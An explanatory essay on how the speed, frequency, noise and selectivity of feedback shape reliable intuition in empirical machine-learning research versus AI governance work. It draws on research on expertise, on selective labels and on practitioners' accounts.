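# Feedback Loops in AI Governance Work and in Empirical Machine-Learning Research

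## When experience produces reliable intuition

A feedback loop returns the result of a judgment to the person who made it. A cook who tastes a sauce gets feedback in seconds, while a forester who chooses which trees to plant may retire before anyone fells them. Psychologists who study expertise have found that what people can learn from experience depends largely on the quality of this feedback. That quality differs a good deal between AI governance work and empirical machine-learning research, two careers that people concerned with the effects of AI often weigh against each other.

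An empirical machine-learning (ML) researcher learns about ML systems mainly by running experiments on them. She trains a model, changes something and measures what happens. An AI governance practitioner researches, drafts, advocates or carries out rules and policies for AI, and may work for a ministry, a regulator, a legislature, a think tank or a company's policy team.

### Two working weeks

An ML researcher starts Monday by checking the training runs that finished over the weekend. In one of them, the loss, a number that training should push down, shot up after a few thousand steps. She has to guess whether the fault lies in the data, a setting or a bug, and decide which to check first. She fixes the code or has a coding agent do it, launches a short run, and has a new curve to look at by the afternoon. On Wednesday, two methods differ by one point on a benchmark (a standard test), and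 she must decide whether the gap is real or whether she needs to repeat both runs. She chooses which older method to compare against, how much computing time to give a half-formed idea, and which results are solid enough for a paper. She also faces slower decisions, such as whether the project deserves another three months and whether the whole line of research will still matter in two years. Researchers call the judgment that guides such open-ended choices "research taste".

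An example from AI governance is someone at a think tank who works on legislation. When a new draft of a bill arrives, he checks whether its definition of covered models would let a large developer avoid the rules or catch a university laboratory by accident. He then writes an alternative clause. On Tuesday he has half an hour with a legislator's aide, so he picks two of six possible points and tries to tell from her questions which one persuaded her. Later in the week he answers an agency's consultation and joins a call with allied organisations about whether to accept a weaker reporting duty in return for an earlier start date. His slower decisions concern which policy goal to pursue (licensing, liability, disclosure or a treaty), whether to push for it this year, and whether the rule would reduce any harm once it was law.

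Both weeks are examples, and a civil servant who enforces a statute or a researcher who trains the largest models would have a different week. But both jobs require tactical judgment about the next step and strategic judgment about which projects or policies are worth pursuing. No one in either job reasons out every decision from the beginning. An answer often just comes to mind, and the practical problem is knowing when to believe it.

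### Intuition as recognition

The most useful treatment of that problem is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), in which two researchers from opposing traditions set out to map their disagreement. Gary Klein, who worked in naturalistic decision making, had spent his career studying experts at work and admiring them. Daniel Kahneman had spent his on experiments in which intuitive judgment failed, a tradition known as "heuristics and biases". After several years of working on the問題 together, they found that they mostly agreed.

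Both men accept a definition of intuition by Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist. A situation provides a cue, the cue gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information provides the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," Simon wrote. On this account, a doctor's hunch is the same sort of event as a child recognising a dog, which the child can do without being able to list the features that make it a dog.

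The definition grew out of research on chess. Simon and William Chase estimated that a master can immediately recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns, which is why a good move occurs to him before he has calculated anything. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) describes an experiment that provides strong evidence for this account. After briefly seeing a position from a real game, masters could reconstruct it far better than weaker players, but their advantage disappeared when the experimenters placed the pieces at random. The random boards didn't match any of the meaningful positions the masters had learned.

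In the 1980s, Klein and two colleagues found the same process in a more dangerous setting when they studied how commanders of firefighting crews choose a course of action without time to compare alternatives. Most commanders generated only one option, though the researchers had expected them to narrow the field to two and weigh them. The commanders recognised the kind of fire, thought of a plausible response, and imagined carrying it out. If they imagined it failing, they altered it, and if they could not easily alter it, they went on to the next most plausible response. The process therefore combines quick recognition with deliberate checking.

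Nurses in neonatal intensive care are the other well-known case. Some of them could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Researchers questioned them in detail about particular incidents and identified a set of cues. Some of these had not yet appeared in medical or nursing publications, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A second study confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital, and its investigators turned the cues into a training programme for new staff. This is strong evidence for intuition because the nurses made their judgements before an independent test confirmed them, and researchers could identify real cues behind those judgements.

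### The two conditions

If intuition is recognition, it can work only when there is something to recognise and the person has had the chance to learn it. Kahneman and Klein base their position on these two conditions.

The first condition is validity. An environment has high validity when observable cues are stably related to later events or to the outcomes of possible actions. A burning building very probably gives signs before it collapses, and an infected infant shows changes before the obvious symptoms. Public information offers no such cue that a stock is about to rise, because traders would already have acted on it and the price would reflect it. A stock picker can therefore study prices all day for thirty years and learn nothing that helps him pick.

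A high-validity environment can still involve a good deal of luck. Poker counts as one because the better bet wins more often over many hands, even though it loses plenty of single ones. Larrick and Feiler define the limit on prediction more formally, drawing on a branch of psychology that has a term for how well anyone could predict an outcome from all the available cues together. No judge can reliably do better than this limit, which for a fair coin is chance.

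The second condition is an adequate opportunity to learn the cues. Kahneman and Klein ask for prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Chess masters need something like ten thousand hours, though most skills take much less. A valid environment does not help a person who has never been in the relevant part of it. For example, an experienced fire crew may still misjudge a skyscraper whose structural supports have lost their heat shielding, because none of them has seen that before. Larrick and Feiler's favourite example of both conditions together is weather forecasting. A forecaster predicts whether it will rain tomorrow, finds out within twenty-four hours, and repeats this every day for years using the same definition of rain. In a study from 1977, when forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. In most studies of judgment, people who are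 90% sure are right about 70% of the time.

People can learn from more than their own mistakes. Larrick and Feiler point out that medical students start from what thousands of earlier studies established and then refine it with patients, rather than discovering treatments one patient at a time. Pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators. When each member of a field sees few outcomes, the members can pool them. But pooled knowledge can also be wrong for a long time. Larrick and Feiler give the example of bloodletting, which doctors accepted for centuries.

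The support for the two conditions is limited. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* reviews existing research and presents a negotiated position. It reports no new experiment and does not quantify how much validity is enough. Its reasoning also runs some risk of circularity, because Kahneman and Klein admit that the validity of an environment is not always easy to determine, and in one important case they infer it from the experts' performance. Philip Tetlock's specialists forecast long-range political events no better than newspaper readers did, and Kahneman and Klein conclude that the events must be unforecastable. That may well be right, but the same inference is impossible in a field where nobody has scored the experts. Anyone assessing the validity of such a field's environment has to examine the cues and outcomes directly.

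In one of their own examples, baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn which players would do well, in a sport that records nearly everything, but still gave too much weight to how a player looked. The two conditions are therefore best read as necessary for skill but not sufficient.

Low-validity environments can still contain some information. A review of 136 studies comparing clinical judgment with mechanical prediction, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, found the mechanical method better in 63, no difference in 65 and the clinicians better in 8. Kahneman and Klein think this is because the cues were weak, and a formula applies a weak cue the same way every time while a person does not, rather than because the clinicians missed strong cues. In one older study, a psychologist built a statistical model of each of 29 clinicians from that clinician's own diagnoses, and the models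 diagnosed new cases better than nearly all the clinicians they imitated. Algorithms have largely taken over the work of loan officers because lending has a measurable outcome and a large body of similar cases. Formulas need both, and someone advising on the third or fourth AI statute ever written has neither.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

Kahneman and Klein hold that sound intuitions feel no different from unsound ones, because memory produces an answer whether or not the person has any skill at the task. When the skill is missing, people tend to answer an easier question in place of the hard one. The substitute comes to mind just as easily, so they cannot tell from the experience where the answer came from.

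In one puzzle, for example, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much is the ball? Ten cents comes to mind at once, but it is wrong because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs five cents. About half the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard who tried the puzzle got it wrong, as did up to 90% at less selective universities, although checking the answer takes only a few seconds.

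Confidence, they argue, depends on how consistent the information is. Five reports that all repeat one rumour make a more coherent story than two independent reports that conflict, so a person with the five will feel surer. Kahneman had experienced this effect as a young man in the Israeli army, when he interviewed candidates for officer training. He felt that he had come to know each one and could predict how he would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were close to worthless, but he felt just as strongly that he knew the next candidate. So even accurate feedback may leave intuition unchanged if it arrives as a table of averages.

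Weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists are a partial exception. They tend to refuse questions outside their competence, and the forecasters' stated confidence matches how often they are right, as the rain figures show. In these jobs, mistakes have quick and visible consequences. Confidence seems to become informative when the same feedback trains both the judgment and the confidence, but a listener can't tell from tone of voice alone whether that has happened. Kahneman and Klein advise ignoring the tone and looking at the environment in which the person made the judgment and at that person's history of learning its rules.

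### Kind and wicked environments

People can learn the wrong lesson from an environment even when its feedback is fast, frequent and apparently clear. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called such environments wicked. One of his examples, which Kahneman and Klein retell, is an early twentieth-century hospital physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He would feel a patient's tongue to confirm his suspicion, and the patient would later fall ill. Because he did not wash his hands between patients, he was spreading the disease himself, and each correct prediction made him more confident in his intuition.

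Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, divide every inference into a setting where a person acquires information and a setting where she applies it. They call the environment kind when the two match closely and wicked when they do not. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, lists the possible mismatches in the blog post *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*. The information a person learns from may include only part of what is relevant to her later judgment, include all of it along with irrelevant information, overlap with it in part, or have nothing in common with it.

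Hiring is a case in which L is too small. A manager sees how the people he hired turned out but not how the rejected candidates would have done, so he cannot learn whether the qualities he selects for make any difference. Shopkeepers have a subtler version of the problem. When stock is left over, a shopkeeper knows exactly how far she overestimated demand, but when the shelves are empty she knows only that she ordered too little. Feiler, Tong and Larrick found in 2013 that people who learn from such records come to underestimate demand, even when they are trained in the underlying principles and rewarded for accuracy. The typhoid physician had a different problem. He was trying to learn how patients would have fared without his visit, but he had visited every patient he checked.

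Writers use the words differently. Larrick and Feiler count delayed or ambiguous feedback as wicked, whereas the 2015 definition depends on how well the two settings match. The difference matters in practice because people learn slowly from accurate feedback that takes five years to arrive, but quickly learn something false from prompt feedback on the wrong question. From here on, "wicked" describes an environment whose feedback is missing or misleading, and delay is treated separately.

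Hogarth and colleagues argue that a persistent error in a kind environment is the person's fault, because she had what she needed and misused it. In a wicked environment, the error may come from the task, and telling people to try harder will not remove it. Brooker applies this to the operators at Chernobyl, who could follow everything experience had taught them and still be wrong about the reactor, because it had design faults they did not know about. People can sometimes structure a learning environment to be kind, and Hogarth and colleagues report that doing so improves judgments of probability.

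### From professions to tasks

If the environment matters this much, some occupations should produce reliable experts and others should not, however able or diligent their members are. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in Experts*, proposed this to explain why decision researchers reported that experts were poor judges while cognitive scientists reported that they were superb. He argued that the two groups had studied different experts. The decision researchers had studied fields that deal with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, and the cognitive scientists had studied fields with stable subject matter, such as physics. In his theory, competence depends on knowledge of the field, psychological traits, cognitive skills, decision strategies and the nature of the task, the last of which earlier work had neglected.

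Kahneman and Klein report how he sorted the professions:

| Evidence on experienced practitioners | Professions |
|---|---|
| Real expertise | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor performance | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
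| On both lists | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Grouping ML researchers with physicists and governance practitioners with intelligence analysts is only partly justified. Policy work is largely about how people and institutions will behave, and both change over time. But the studies of physicists that Larrick and Feiler describe concern people solving physics problems, where experts go straight to the governing principle, such as the conservation of momentum, and novices look at surface features, such as an inclined plane. The studies don't show whether physicists are good at choosing which physics to do, so they are not evidence that an ML researcher's intuitions about research directions are reliable.

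The bottom row of the table suggests that it is better to ask about skill in particular activities than in whole professions. Nurses, physicians and auditors show real skill in some of their activities and none in others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule in professional life. An auditor may be excellent on accounts receivable and weak on signs of fraud. Weather forecasters do better with temperature and rainfall than with hail. Financial analysts can judge whether a company will do well commercially but not whether its shares are underpriced, although the two questions sound similar and call on the same knowledge.

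That resemblance makes fractionation dangerous. An intelligence analyst knows a great deal about a conflict, and her short-term forecasts regularly prove correct. She then offers a long-term forecast with the authority earned by that record, although feedback on long-term forecasts is late, rare and open to dispute. Neither she nor her audience can easily see where her skill ends. Similarly, a governance practitioner could be very good at judging how a committee's staff will receive a clause but have no skill at judging whether the clause will prevent an accident. An ML researcher could diagnose a failing run from the shape of a curve but pick projects no better than a newcomer. Finding out whether either pattern holds requires separate evidence for each task.

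### Five questions for any loop

The work on expertise suggests five things to find out about a particular judgment before trusting an intuition about it.

1. How long does the loop take? The forecaster waits a day. The longer the wait, the fewer rounds of correction fit into a career, and the less a person remembers of what she actually thought at the time.

2. How often does it repeat? Larrick and Feiler compare the ideal learning environment to a video game, which gives the player hundreds of attempts and an immediate fresh start after each failure. Many large decisions in ordinary life come once.

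3. How noisy is it? Noise is variation in the result that has nothing to do with the quality of the judgment. A poker player can learn through a lot of it because there are so many hands. The same amount of noise in a decision that someone makes four times would bury the lesson.

4. Can the person isolate the cause? To know what an action did, she needs some idea of the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it. Confounding gets in the way: other causes change at the same time, and she cannot assign the effect to one of them. An emergency physician who hears months later that a patient recovered does not know how much to credit to the first treatment, how much to later ones and how much to the patient. The typhoid physician would have passed the first three questions comfortably and failed here.

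5. Does the signal measure what matters? People often have to learn from a proxy signal, an early and observable result that they use in place of the outcome they care about. For the ML researcher it may be a benchmark score, when what she wants to know is how a model will behave in use. The governance practitioner may see his clause survive into the final text of a law whose effect on accidents nobody will be able to judge for years.

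## How delay, noise and missing outcomes limit learning

We can use arithmetic to estimate how the frequency and noisiness of feedback limit learning. Suppose a colleague claims to have good instincts about a recurring yes-or-no question that a guesser would get right half the time. She is in fact right 60% of the time, a modest but useful edge. How many of her predictions would someone have to score to tell her apart from a guesser?

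### An illustrative calculation

The answer depends on how much error the scorer will put up with. A common choice is a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, under which a pure guesser passes about one time in twenty and the skilled colleague passes four times in five. The formula for the number of predictions, N, appears in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology:

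$$N \ge \left(\frac{a\,s_0 + b\,s_1}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

Here p₀ is the guesser's accuracy (0.5) and p₁ is the colleague's (0.6). The values a and b come from the normal curve and express the error rates: a is 1.645 for the 5% test and b is 0.842 for 80% power. The terms s₀ and s₁ measure how much luck there is in a single prediction, and each is the square root of p(1 − p) for its own p. With the numbers filled in:

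$$N \ge \left(\frac{1.645\times\sqrt{0.25} + 0.842\times\sqrt{0.24}}{0.1}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.8225+0.4125}{0.1}\right)^2 = 12.35^2 \approx 153$$

So the scorer needs about 153 predictions, and the colleague passes if she gets roughly 87 of them right. The handbook recommends a small correction for using the normal curve, which would raise the total to 163. The size of her edge affects the total far more. Someone who is right 70% of the time needs only about 37 predictions, while someone right 55% of the time needs about 617.

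NIST illustrates the formula with a factory manager who wants to detect a rise in his defect rate from 10% to 20%. He has to inspect about 102 items, which a busy production line might make in a morning. Judgments about research and policy come more slowly. The rates in this table are invented but plausible for the two working weeks described earlier.

| Scored predictions | An ML judgment that might come at this rate | A policy judgment that might come at this rate | Time to reach 153 |
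|---|---|---|---|
| Ten a week | Whether a small change will lower the loss in a short run | Whether colleagues will accept a suggested edit, in a busy drafting period | About 15 weeks |
| Two a week | Whether a run of several days will beat its baseline | Whether a legislator's aide will take up a point | About a year and a half |
| Four a year | Whether a project will produce a publishable result | Whether a bill will get out of committee | About 38 years |

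In either career, the same person makes the judgments in every row of the table. Some policies exist to prevent disasters so rare that none may occur during a person's whole career, so feedback on these policies can be slower than the feedback in the bottom row.

The table leaves out the wait for each result. If every outcome took three years to arrive, a person making ten predictions a week would finish the test in three years and 15 weeks. She would have made about 1,500 predictions before learning anything from the first, and any mistake in her thinking would affect all of them.

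Guessing also doesn't always give 50% accuracy. If nine in ten bills die in committee, someone who predicts that every bill will die is right 90% of the time without knowing anything about committees. To show skill, a practitioner with a similar record has to beat this rule, and the evidence for that would come mainly from the few bills that survive.

### When the score is sometimes wrong

The figure of 153 assumes that the scorer always records the outcome correctly, which is harder with real outcomes. An ML researcher may conclude that a change helped when the gain came from a lucky random seed, and a policy practitioner may mistake an aide's politeness for a sign that an argument worked.

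Suppose that 30% of outcomes, picked at random, go into the record the wrong way round. Of the colleague's correct predictions, 70% still count as correct, and so do 30% of her wrong ones. Her accuracy on paper is therefore 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. The guesser's stays at 0.5, so her visible edge has shrunk from ten points to four, and the formula now gives

$$N \ge \left(\frac{1.645\times 0.5 + 0.842\times\sqrt{0.54\times 0.46}}{0.04}\right)^2 \approx 964$$

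At ten predictions a week this takes nearly two years, at two a week more than nine years, and at four a year 241 years. An error rate of e multiplies the visible edge by 1 − 2e, which multiplies the number of predictions needed by about 1/(1 − 2e)². An error rate of 30% therefore makes the test about six times as long, a rate of 40% makes it about twenty-five times as long, and at 50% the record contains no information.

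The same two effects occur in machine learning. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* describes datasets of chest X-rays in which many of the diagnoses are wrong. With random errors of this kind, a model needs more examples to reach the same performance and looks less accurate than it is. Similarly, the colleague is still right 60% of the time, although her record will show 54%.

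Even a perfectly recorded outcome is a noisy measure of judgment because it usually also depends on luck, as *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out. Decision theorists therefore recommend judging a decision by the reasoning behind it. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, see merit in this but doubt that people can do it, because outcomes are visible and often clear, reasoning is complicated to assess, and everyone has spent a lifetime learning from outcomes.

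### What counting outcomes leaves out

The calculation gives the time needed to verify a skill, which can be longer or shorter than the time needed to acquire it. A few games will show that a chess master is better than a beginner, though the master needed years of practice. By contrast, a drafter who learns from one angry phone call that his definition of "developer" covers university laboratories will check for that problem from then on, without needing 153 calls to confirm it.

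The phone call taught him so much because the caller explained what was wrong. A yes-or-no score carries at most one bit of information, and most real cases contain much more. A failed training run leaves a loss curve and the examples that the model got wrong. An aide who turns down a clause may say which company objected and what wording it would accept. People with few cases can therefore learn faster than the table suggests, provided they can tell which details mattered. The Vietnam War produced plenty of detail, yet Einhorn and Hogarth mention it as a case where it is unclear what, if anything, the United States learned.

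The table is also too optimistic because it treats a prediction from year one as equally relevant in year 38. Hogarth and colleagues describe a personnel manager whose selection test has always worked well. The local university then lowers its admission standards and the strongest candidates disappear from the pool, but the manager doesn't notice and keeps applying what he learned from the old pool. An election can likewise make a practitioner's knowledge of a committee outdated, and a new generation of models can do the same to a researcher's sense of which training tricks help. People can learn to predict some changes, such as the seasons, but neither of these follows a pattern regular enough to predict what comes next.

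Lessons from past cases expire, which limits how many cases a person can learn from. If a policy environment stays roughly the same for five years, a judgment that comes up four times a year yields 20 cases in that time. To pass the same test on 20 cases, a person would have to be right about 80% of the time. Someone could therefore have a moderate but useful skill at such a judgment, and neither they nor anyone else could establish it from the score alone.

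### Why more data does not repair biased feedback

Random errors cancel out over enough cases, so waiting for more cases is in principle a remedy. Systematic errors remain, and Hogarth and colleagues warn that larger samples may then not help. One source of systematic error is present in almost any job that involves choosing.

Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised this problem for machine learning in 2017, in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Labels are the recorded outcomes of cases, and they are selective when an earlier human decision determined which outcomes anyone could observe. Their main example is bail. A judge finds out whether a defendant would return to court only if she releases him, and the defendants she releases are not a random sample of all defendants. Medical statisticians have a closely related problem called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective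 Labels* (2026) traces to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983. Doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients who already look ill, so estimates of the first examination's accuracy can be wrong.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that there is no useful limit to how wrong a learner can go when it sees outcomes only for the cases it accepts. In its example, a lender scores each applicant by multiplying one feature, which is either +1 or −1, by a weight that cannot be negative, and lends to those who score zero or more. Every applicant would repay, but nine in ten have the −1 feature, so any positive weight excludes them. If the lender could see all the outcomes, the best weight would be zero and everyone would get a loan. But the lender sees outcomes only for the tenth who were accepted, all of whom repay, and retraining on them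 pushes the weight up to the highest value the model permits. Processing more applicants could make the lender surer of the mistake, because every new outcome would come from someone with the +1 feature.

Just as a lender sees repayment only on the loans it approves, ML researchers see results only for the ideas they give computing time. A researcher with ten ideas and enough compute for three will learn how those three turned out. If she has a groundless dislike of one type of method, she won't run it, so she won't get the results that could change her mind. In policy work, a coalition that chooses a disclosure bill over a licensing bill may eventually see how disclosure works in practice. It won't see what licensing would have done in the same country in the same years, so it can't tell from experience whether it chose well.

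Early bad luck makes this worse. Hogarth and colleagues describe the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid whatever went badly the first time. A researcher whose first attempt at a method failed because of a bug may never try it again, and a practitioner may give up on a legislator's office after one bad meeting. Misplaced pessimism tends to last longer than misplaced enthusiasm, because people keep trying the things they like and eventually notice the failures, but they get no more evidence about the things they avoid.

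De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard methods of adjusting for unrepresentative samples often fail on selective labels. Giving more weight to the rare accepted cases of some type, for example, cannot work if no cases of that type were accepted. Variation in who decides does help. New York City assigns bail cases to judges almost at random, and *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* uses this to correct for the missing outcomes of people who were detained. A lenient judge releases people whom a strict one would have held, and their behaviour is evidence about the strict judge's decisions. This approach is hard to apply to legislation, because legislatures do not receive bills at random and there are few legislatures to compare.

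### When acting on a judgment hides its errors

Selective labels remove some outcomes, and acting on a judgment can change the ones that remain. In 1978 the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth published a formal model, summarised in their 1981 review, of how these two effects together could produce confidence in poor judgment. In the model, someone makes an overall judgment of each option, accepts those that look good and later checks how they did. The success rate she sees depends on her ability, but also on the base rate (the share of all options that would have succeeded), the selection ratio (the share she accepts) and any effect of her own effort on the options she accepts. Einhorn and Hogarth found a wide range of conditions under which people could learn and keep an unjustified confidence.

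Suppose a researcher has 100 ideas, of which 60 would work. She cannot tell which, so she picks 20 at random. On average, 12 of them would work anyway. She then puts weeks of care into all 20, which rescues half of the eight that would have failed. Sixteen of her 20 choices succeed, and an 80% success rate feels to her like excellent taste in ideas. But on average, 48 of the 80 ideas she turned down would also have worked. Ten times as many ideas would give her a more precise estimate of her success rate but still no information about her taste.

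In ML, the effort often goes into tuning a method's settings. A researcher who believes in a new method tunes it for a fortnight and runs the older method on its default settings. The new method wins, but the older one might have won if the researcher had tuned it instead and left the new one on its defaults. In policy, the director of an advocacy group decides that one of two bills can pass, so he assigns it his best staff and uses most of his favours on it. That bill passes and the other, which nobody worked on, fails. He counts both results as evidence that he can predict what a legislature will do.

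Outcomes can also be missing in intensive care. When doctors expect that a patient will not recover after cardiac arrest, they may withdraw life support, and the patient's death then doesn't show whether the forecast was right. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) studies such cases using estimates of recovery potential from 38 leading specialists. This is a reasonable approach when the outcome can't be observed, and policy evaluators sometimes have to do something similar. But other experts' opinions can't show whether experts' intuitions are accurate.

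Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter who thinks he can spot generous tippers and gives them better service. The service affects the tip, so his predictions come true. To find out whether he has any skill, he could serve some of the promising customers badly and some of the unpromising ones well. If his judgment is sound, the experiment will cost him money. Einhorn and Hogarth doubt that people in his position would choose to learn even if they understood the problem.

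On this point, the two careers probably differ most in what someone must give up to run the waiter's experiment. An ML researcher can reserve one run in ten for ideas she expects to fail, and give the older method the same fortnight of tuning as the new one. Both use up computing time. The director would have to neglect a bill he believes in and use up favours on one he thinks is doomed, while his allies watched. He can still experiment with small choices, such as tossing a coin to decide which of two arguments opens a meeting. He can also write down predictions about bills his group is not working on, since he will see what happens to them anyway. From the results he can learn whether he is good at predicting which bills pass, but not whether his own work affects which ones do.

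## What practitioners in both careers say about their feedback

The rates in the table of predictions were guesses, and people who do the work can correct them. A practitioner knows how long she waits for a result, who reacts to her work and what she does in the meantime. Her view of whether her own judgment is accurate is much less reliable, because unsound intuitions feel the same as sound ones. People who publish advice about a career have also usually done well in it. Much of the advice on AI careers comes from one fairly small community that worries about the risks of advanced systems.

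### How ML researchers describe learning taste

In 2025, Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks) at Google DeepMind, described how researchers develop "taste". He uses the word broadly, for the intuitions that help a researcher choose a problem, tell a meaningful anomaly from an artefact, design an experiment that separates two explanations, and decide which finding a paper should be about. He compares acquiring these intuitions to training a neural network, which starts out bad at its task and improves only as it sees data. For a researcher, the data are past decisions and how they turned out.

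Nanda sorts research skills by how quickly they get feedback. A single round takes minutes or hours for writing, running and debugging experiments. It takes weeks for judgments about what to prioritise and when to abandon a project, and it may take months for the quality of a research idea to become clear.

His training plan for newcomers follows the same order. They begin with projects of one to five days, then work in sprints of one or two weeks, reviewing each sprint before deciding whether to continue. He tells them to borrow their early ideas, for example by extending a published paper, because learning to generate good ideas takes a long time. The difference between tactical and strategic judgment therefore affects how people in the field train.

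Nanda also says he experiences research taste as excitement about unexpected structure, aversion to messiness, and unease when an attractive explanation has a weak point. He warns that researchers usually become confident in their intuitions well before those intuitions are reliable, and he often mentors people who are too attached to flawed ideas. He says his hunches have a decent hit rate but gives no figures. Studies that score ML researchers' predictions are better evidence of how accurate such hunches are.

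Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), a rough note by another interpretability researcher, uses "taste" more narrowly, to mean the ability to choose good problems. Olah writes that testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets feedback on her taste only a few times a year. That is close to the "four a year" row of the table, so an ML researcher may get feedback on her choice of projects about as rarely as someone choosing which bills to support.

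One of Olah's remedies is to pay attention when other people try ideas you have had. A researcher who brainstorms a lot may have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one she pursues, and occasionally somebody else publishes one of the rest. This can be painful, but it shows her how an idea she never tested turned out, which selective labels would otherwise hide. She will mostly hear about successes, though, because researchers publish fewer of their failures.

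### What governance researchers can find out

*AI policy and strategy research*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that several experts warn that much research on AI governance may prove useless. Results take a long time to appear. When a government does enact a policy, a researcher usually can't tell whether her work made a difference, or even whether the policy was good. She might find her own wording in a statute and still not know whether the policy is a good one.

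The guide's main success story has this difficulty. In 2019, researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, began studying export controls and other AI policies when few policymakers were thinking about the technology. Within a few years they were testifying to Congress about hardware controls, and the centre's founding director went on to advise the president. This is good evidence that policymakers wanted the research, but it doesn't show whether the resulting policies did more good than harm. One critic from the AI risk community suspects that the chip controls are helping to drive an arms race between the United States and China, though the critic admits that the overall effect of such work is hard to judge.

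Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two Princeton computer scientists, describe the same problem from experience in *Tech policy is only frustrating 90% of the time*. (The 90% is a figure of speech.) They say that most of their engagement with policymakers has no discernible impact, but that the occasional success matters far more than anything they could achieve through academic work. They also point out that scholars can more or less track their influence through citations, while policy influence usually comes without attribution and can take longer. A wasted meeting and an influential one may therefore look the same for years. And if even good work usually fails, skilled and unskilled practitioners will both have long records of apparent failure.

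*What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2026) is more hopeful. Wagstaff worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory for nearly two decades, partly on machine learning for space exploration, and then advised Senator Mark Kelly on AI in 2023 and 2024. She tells other scientists that individual voices can have a large influence. Her slides cite more than 10,000 comments received by the White House on its AI Action Plan. Congressional staff may well listen to experts, as she says, but someone who sent in one of those comments would struggle to find out whether anybody used it.

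### What government staff see

Government staff report getting feedback much faster. Dean Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in mid-April 2025 and led the drafting of the AI Action Plan. Part of his job was to get other agencies to agree to the text. By his own account, his first meeting with them went disastrously until a more experienced colleague rescued it. He was getting the hang of it by the second or third, and after the fourth a veteran staffer praised how he had run it. He improved with each attempt, much as an ML researcher does when learning to debug.

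Ball also had very little time to deliberate. On the first day, a staffer in his position might have 20 or 30 minutes to think about an incoming question, but by the end of the first month even five minutes was rare. Work at that pace has to rely heavily on intuition. The feedback he describes could train his intuition for which agency would object and how to win it over, but not for whether the plan's policies would work.

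The White House published the plan on July 23, and by August 11 Ball had announced his departure, according to MeriTalk's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI*. He explained on Lawfare's podcast that implementation is "an entirely separate skillset" and one he doesn't have.

*A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow* (2026) describes the varied feedback the roboticist Anna Nickelson got during a year in a Senate office. Her senator's committee held a hearing or a markup (a session at which members amend a bill) almost every week, and she and her colleagues spent two to five days preparing him for each one he planned to attend. One question she helped write set off an uproar on Twitter, and a bill she had worked on unexpectedly became a major news story. Halfway through the year, she met a fellow from another office who was excited about their committee's first markup, when Nickelson's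 committee was already on its twelfth. So two people with the same job title can have very different opportunities to learn the same skill.

These jobs often end before the policies have had any effect. Wagstaff worked on a bill to teach consumers about AI, which two senators introduced in July 2024. A companion bill followed in the House that September, and in May 2025 the proposal returned in the next Congress, combined with another bill on AI education. That was the latest step she listed in February 2026, more than a year after leaving the senator's office. A former adviser can follow a bill in the news, but she is no longer there to compare the result with her original reasons, and her successor may not know them.

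Fellowships are short, so these accounts probably exaggerate how often staff miss the results of their decisions. Career civil servants stay on when administrations change, but 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* describes high turnover in these roles and tells applicants to expect real uncertainty about whether a policy they helped enact did any good. It adds that a harmful policy is much harder to reverse than a misguided think-tank report. An ML researcher who distrusts a result can usually run the experiment again.

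### What advocates count as success

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez describes the fastest feedback in any of the governance accounts. She is a policy adviser at ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 she briefed more than 70 UK parliamentarians, or two or three a week. She suggests keeping about 80% of a pitch constant and using the rest to try new arguments, much as a researcher changes one part of an experiment.

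Parliamentarians are too polite to say that a meeting wasted their time, so García Martínez looks for actions, such as an introduction to a colleague or an offer to sponsor an event. About one in three of the lawmakers she met publicly supported the campaign. People had told the group at the outset that no lawmaker would sign such a strong statement, but some did within months. Someone who does this for a year could learn a lot about persuading legislators. A ControlAI impact report lists similar results: over 200 parliamentarians briefed, more than 110 UK supporters, two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in Canada. These results all come before any change in the law, and it is the group's own judgment that its work led to the hearings.

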